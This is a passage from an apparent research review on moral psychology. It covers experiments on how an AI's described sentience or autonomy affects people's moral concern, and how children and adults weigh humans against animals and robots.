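| Mind attributed to Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 |
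| Support for treating AI well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Belief that fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Seeing AI as harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for banning advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

The other two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, combined the descriptions, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Participants gave AI the least moral consideration when Corion was neither. In the larger experiment, they did not give AI significantly more consideration when Corion had both capacities than when it had only one. In both experiments, describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as more harmful, but describing it as sentient did not.

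Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increases moral consideration more than autonomy does, but their evidence is mixed. Sentience had the larger effect when they varied both capacities together, but autonomy did when they tested each in a separate experiment. In the largest experiment, each capacity accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in support for treating AI well.

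The effect of sentience fits the idea that people care about whatever they think can feel, including animals. The effect of autonomy fits less well, because participants who read that Corion pursued its own goals but felt nothing still gave AI more consideration than those who read that it did neither. Some may have doubted that anything so independent could lack feelings, since reading about autonomy led participants to see slightly more sentience. The experiments did not include questions about animals, so they do not show whether reading about a hen's independence would change attitudes to hens in the same way.

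### Whether concern carries over between animals and AI

Neither the perspective-taking experiments nor the Corion ones tested whether raising concern for animals changes concern for AI, or the reverse.

In Ladak and colleagues' simulated-brain experiment, participants also rated their moral concern for farmed pigs, dogs, other people, family, trees and rocks. The researchers averaged these six ratings into a measure of general concern. Controlling for this measure hardly changed the indirect effects, so the researchers inferred that taking the brain's perspective had not increased concern for other beings. In the pig experiment, a similar control reduced the effects by about a third, so part of the extra concern seems to have extended to other beings.

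This result provides little evidence about whether concern for AI spreads to animals. The average gave pigs and dogs no more weight than trees and rocks, and perspective taking had not increased concern for simulated brains overall, so there was no increase that could spread. The article does not report how closely concern for simulated brains correlates with concern for farmed pigs, but the same 273 people rated both and the data are public, so anyone could calculate it.

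Attitudes can spread from one kind of being to another. In Brock Bastian's experiments, stressing the similarity of animals to humans increased concern for marginalised people. Ladak and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz in which negative attitudes to artificial entities spread to groups of people whom participants saw as outsiders. If attitudes to animals and to AI can each affect attitudes to humans, they might also affect each other.

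Any such influence is probably small. Reading that Corion was sentient increased how much of a mind people saw in it by 2.14 standard deviations, but strengthened their belief that fairness applies to AI in general by only 0.26. Changing attitudes to a pig should affect attitudes to AI even less. If an appeal raised concern for animals by a quarter of a standard deviation and concern for AI by a third as much, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change in concern for AI. A null result from a few hundred people would therefore be weak evidence against an effect.

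An appeal that openly compares animals with machines could also fail because people reject the comparison. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of humans mistreating robots and asked how they would react if the victim were an animal. Among those who watched someone pull the legs off a spider-like robot, most distinguished sharply between robots and animals, often because an animal is alive and feels pain. People who saw someone kick a two-legged robot were more sympathetic. One said, before being asked about animals, that they felt bad for it as they would for a mistreated pet, so some people make the comparison unprompted. Another wanted robots to have the same protection from mistreatment as animals. But neither remark shows that thinking about animals changed anyone's view of robots.

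### Children's choices between humans and animals

Studies of children can show whether people acquire the two biases at the same age and for the same reasons. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and their colleagues asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9, and 222 adults, to imagine two sinking boats. Participants could save one boat or say that they couldn't decide.

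| Choice | Group | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Could not decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One human or one dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| One human or one pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of the adults saved the human. The results were similar when the researchers left out children who seemed to pick whichever boat held more, such as those who saved ten plates instead of a person. In another study, 61 children and 64 adults predicted whom a man who "always does the right thing" would save. The children again favoured humans much less than the adults did, so the difference does not merely reflect children's fondness for dogs.

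Children's ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are, and how much they can feel, were similar to adults' ratings. Adults' stronger preference for humans therefore doesn't seem to come from seeing less mind in animals than children do. Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn from society that humans are morally special, perhaps in adolescence, when they find out more about how humans use animals.

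The children's preference for humans did not change significantly between the ages of 5 and 9. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) asked 151 children aged 4 to 10 to place 24 pictures of people, animals and parts of the environment in circles of concern. In this study, older children did show more concern for humans relative to other living things. The different methods may explain why the results differ. A child who cares slightly more about people than dogs can place them in different circles and still be unable to choose which to save from drowning.

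Other research supports the difference between children and adults. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* describes a Polish replication of the boat study and a British study in which children aged 9 to 11 scored lower than adults on a speciesism questionnaire. But dogs may be an unusually favourable case. In *How Do Children Value Animals?*, Neldner and Wilks note that children love pets but fear snakes and spiders, so children might show much less sympathy if the boat study used those animals.

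### Children's concern for robots

Young children also seem to care more about robots than adults do. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told stories to 116 children aged 4 to 13 and a separate sample of 156 adults. In the stories, someone pushed a character called Drew to the ground or called him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. Both groups judged what Drew could feel and do, and how much the mistreatment had hurt him, on a scale from 0 to 3.

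| Judgement | Group | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity for feelings | Children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| | Adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Thinking and self-control | Children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| | Adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Hurt by the mistreatment | Children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| | Adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults thought the robot could think but hardly feel, while children thought it could do both. In a further experiment with 148 children aged 5 to 10, older children attributed fewer feelings to the robot than younger children did, and thought mistreating it was more acceptable. Children who saw less feeling in a character tended to think mistreating it was more acceptable.

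In the last experiment, 151 children each had four tokens, which they could keep and exchange for a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. On average they gave the robot about as much as the boy, though older children gave the robot relatively less. Some children even gave tokens to the rock. The children may have been pretending, or trying to look generous in front of the experimenter, so their giving is weak evidence that they cared about the robot for its own sake.

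Even young children may put humans first when the stakes are high. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, gave Chinese preschoolers dilemmas about a vehicle heading towards humans or robots. The children rated saving a human who had behaved immorally as more appropriate than saving an equally immoral robot, but made no such distinction when both had behaved well. This suggests that children would protect a human regardless of behaviour, but that whether they would protect a robot depends on how it has behaved. The result is tentative, because the researchers did not find a significant difference between these dilemmas and similar ones about breaking social rules, such as jumping a queue.

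### Whether the two biases grow together

Bias against robots seems to develop earlier than bias against animals. Between the ages of 5 and 10, children increasingly deny that robots have feelings, while the boat study found no change between 5 and 9 in children's preference for humans over animals. Both biases may still be developing in adolescence. Reinecke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 15-year-olds were less likely than 9- and 12-year-olds to treat a robot as having a mind and moral standing.

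The reasons for the two changes also seem to differ. Adults see about as much feeling in dogs and pigs as children do but give them less priority, whereas they see much less feeling in robots than children do. Much of the decline in concern for robots may therefore come from correcting a mistake rather than acquiring a prejudice, as when a child stops believing that a toy bear feels pain. In the experiment with 148 children, the difference between how acceptable it was to mistreat the boy and the toy bear grew with age at least as much as the difference between the boy and the robot.

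In 2019, Kristyn Sommer and colleagues asked children aged 4 to 10 about the moral worth of living things and robots. Wilks and Caviola report that the children thought it equally wrong to physically hurt a dog or a child, but worse to give the child away. Reinecke and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that children care more than adults about at least some robots. Both findings fit the later experiments, but neither shows when the two biases develop.

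Even if both biases did grow at the same age, they might be unrelated. Children's feet and vocabularies grow together, but among children of the same age, those with bigger feet do not know more words. To show a link, researchers would have to find that ten-year-olds who still value a dog as much as a person are also more likely than their peers to think it wrong to push a robot over.
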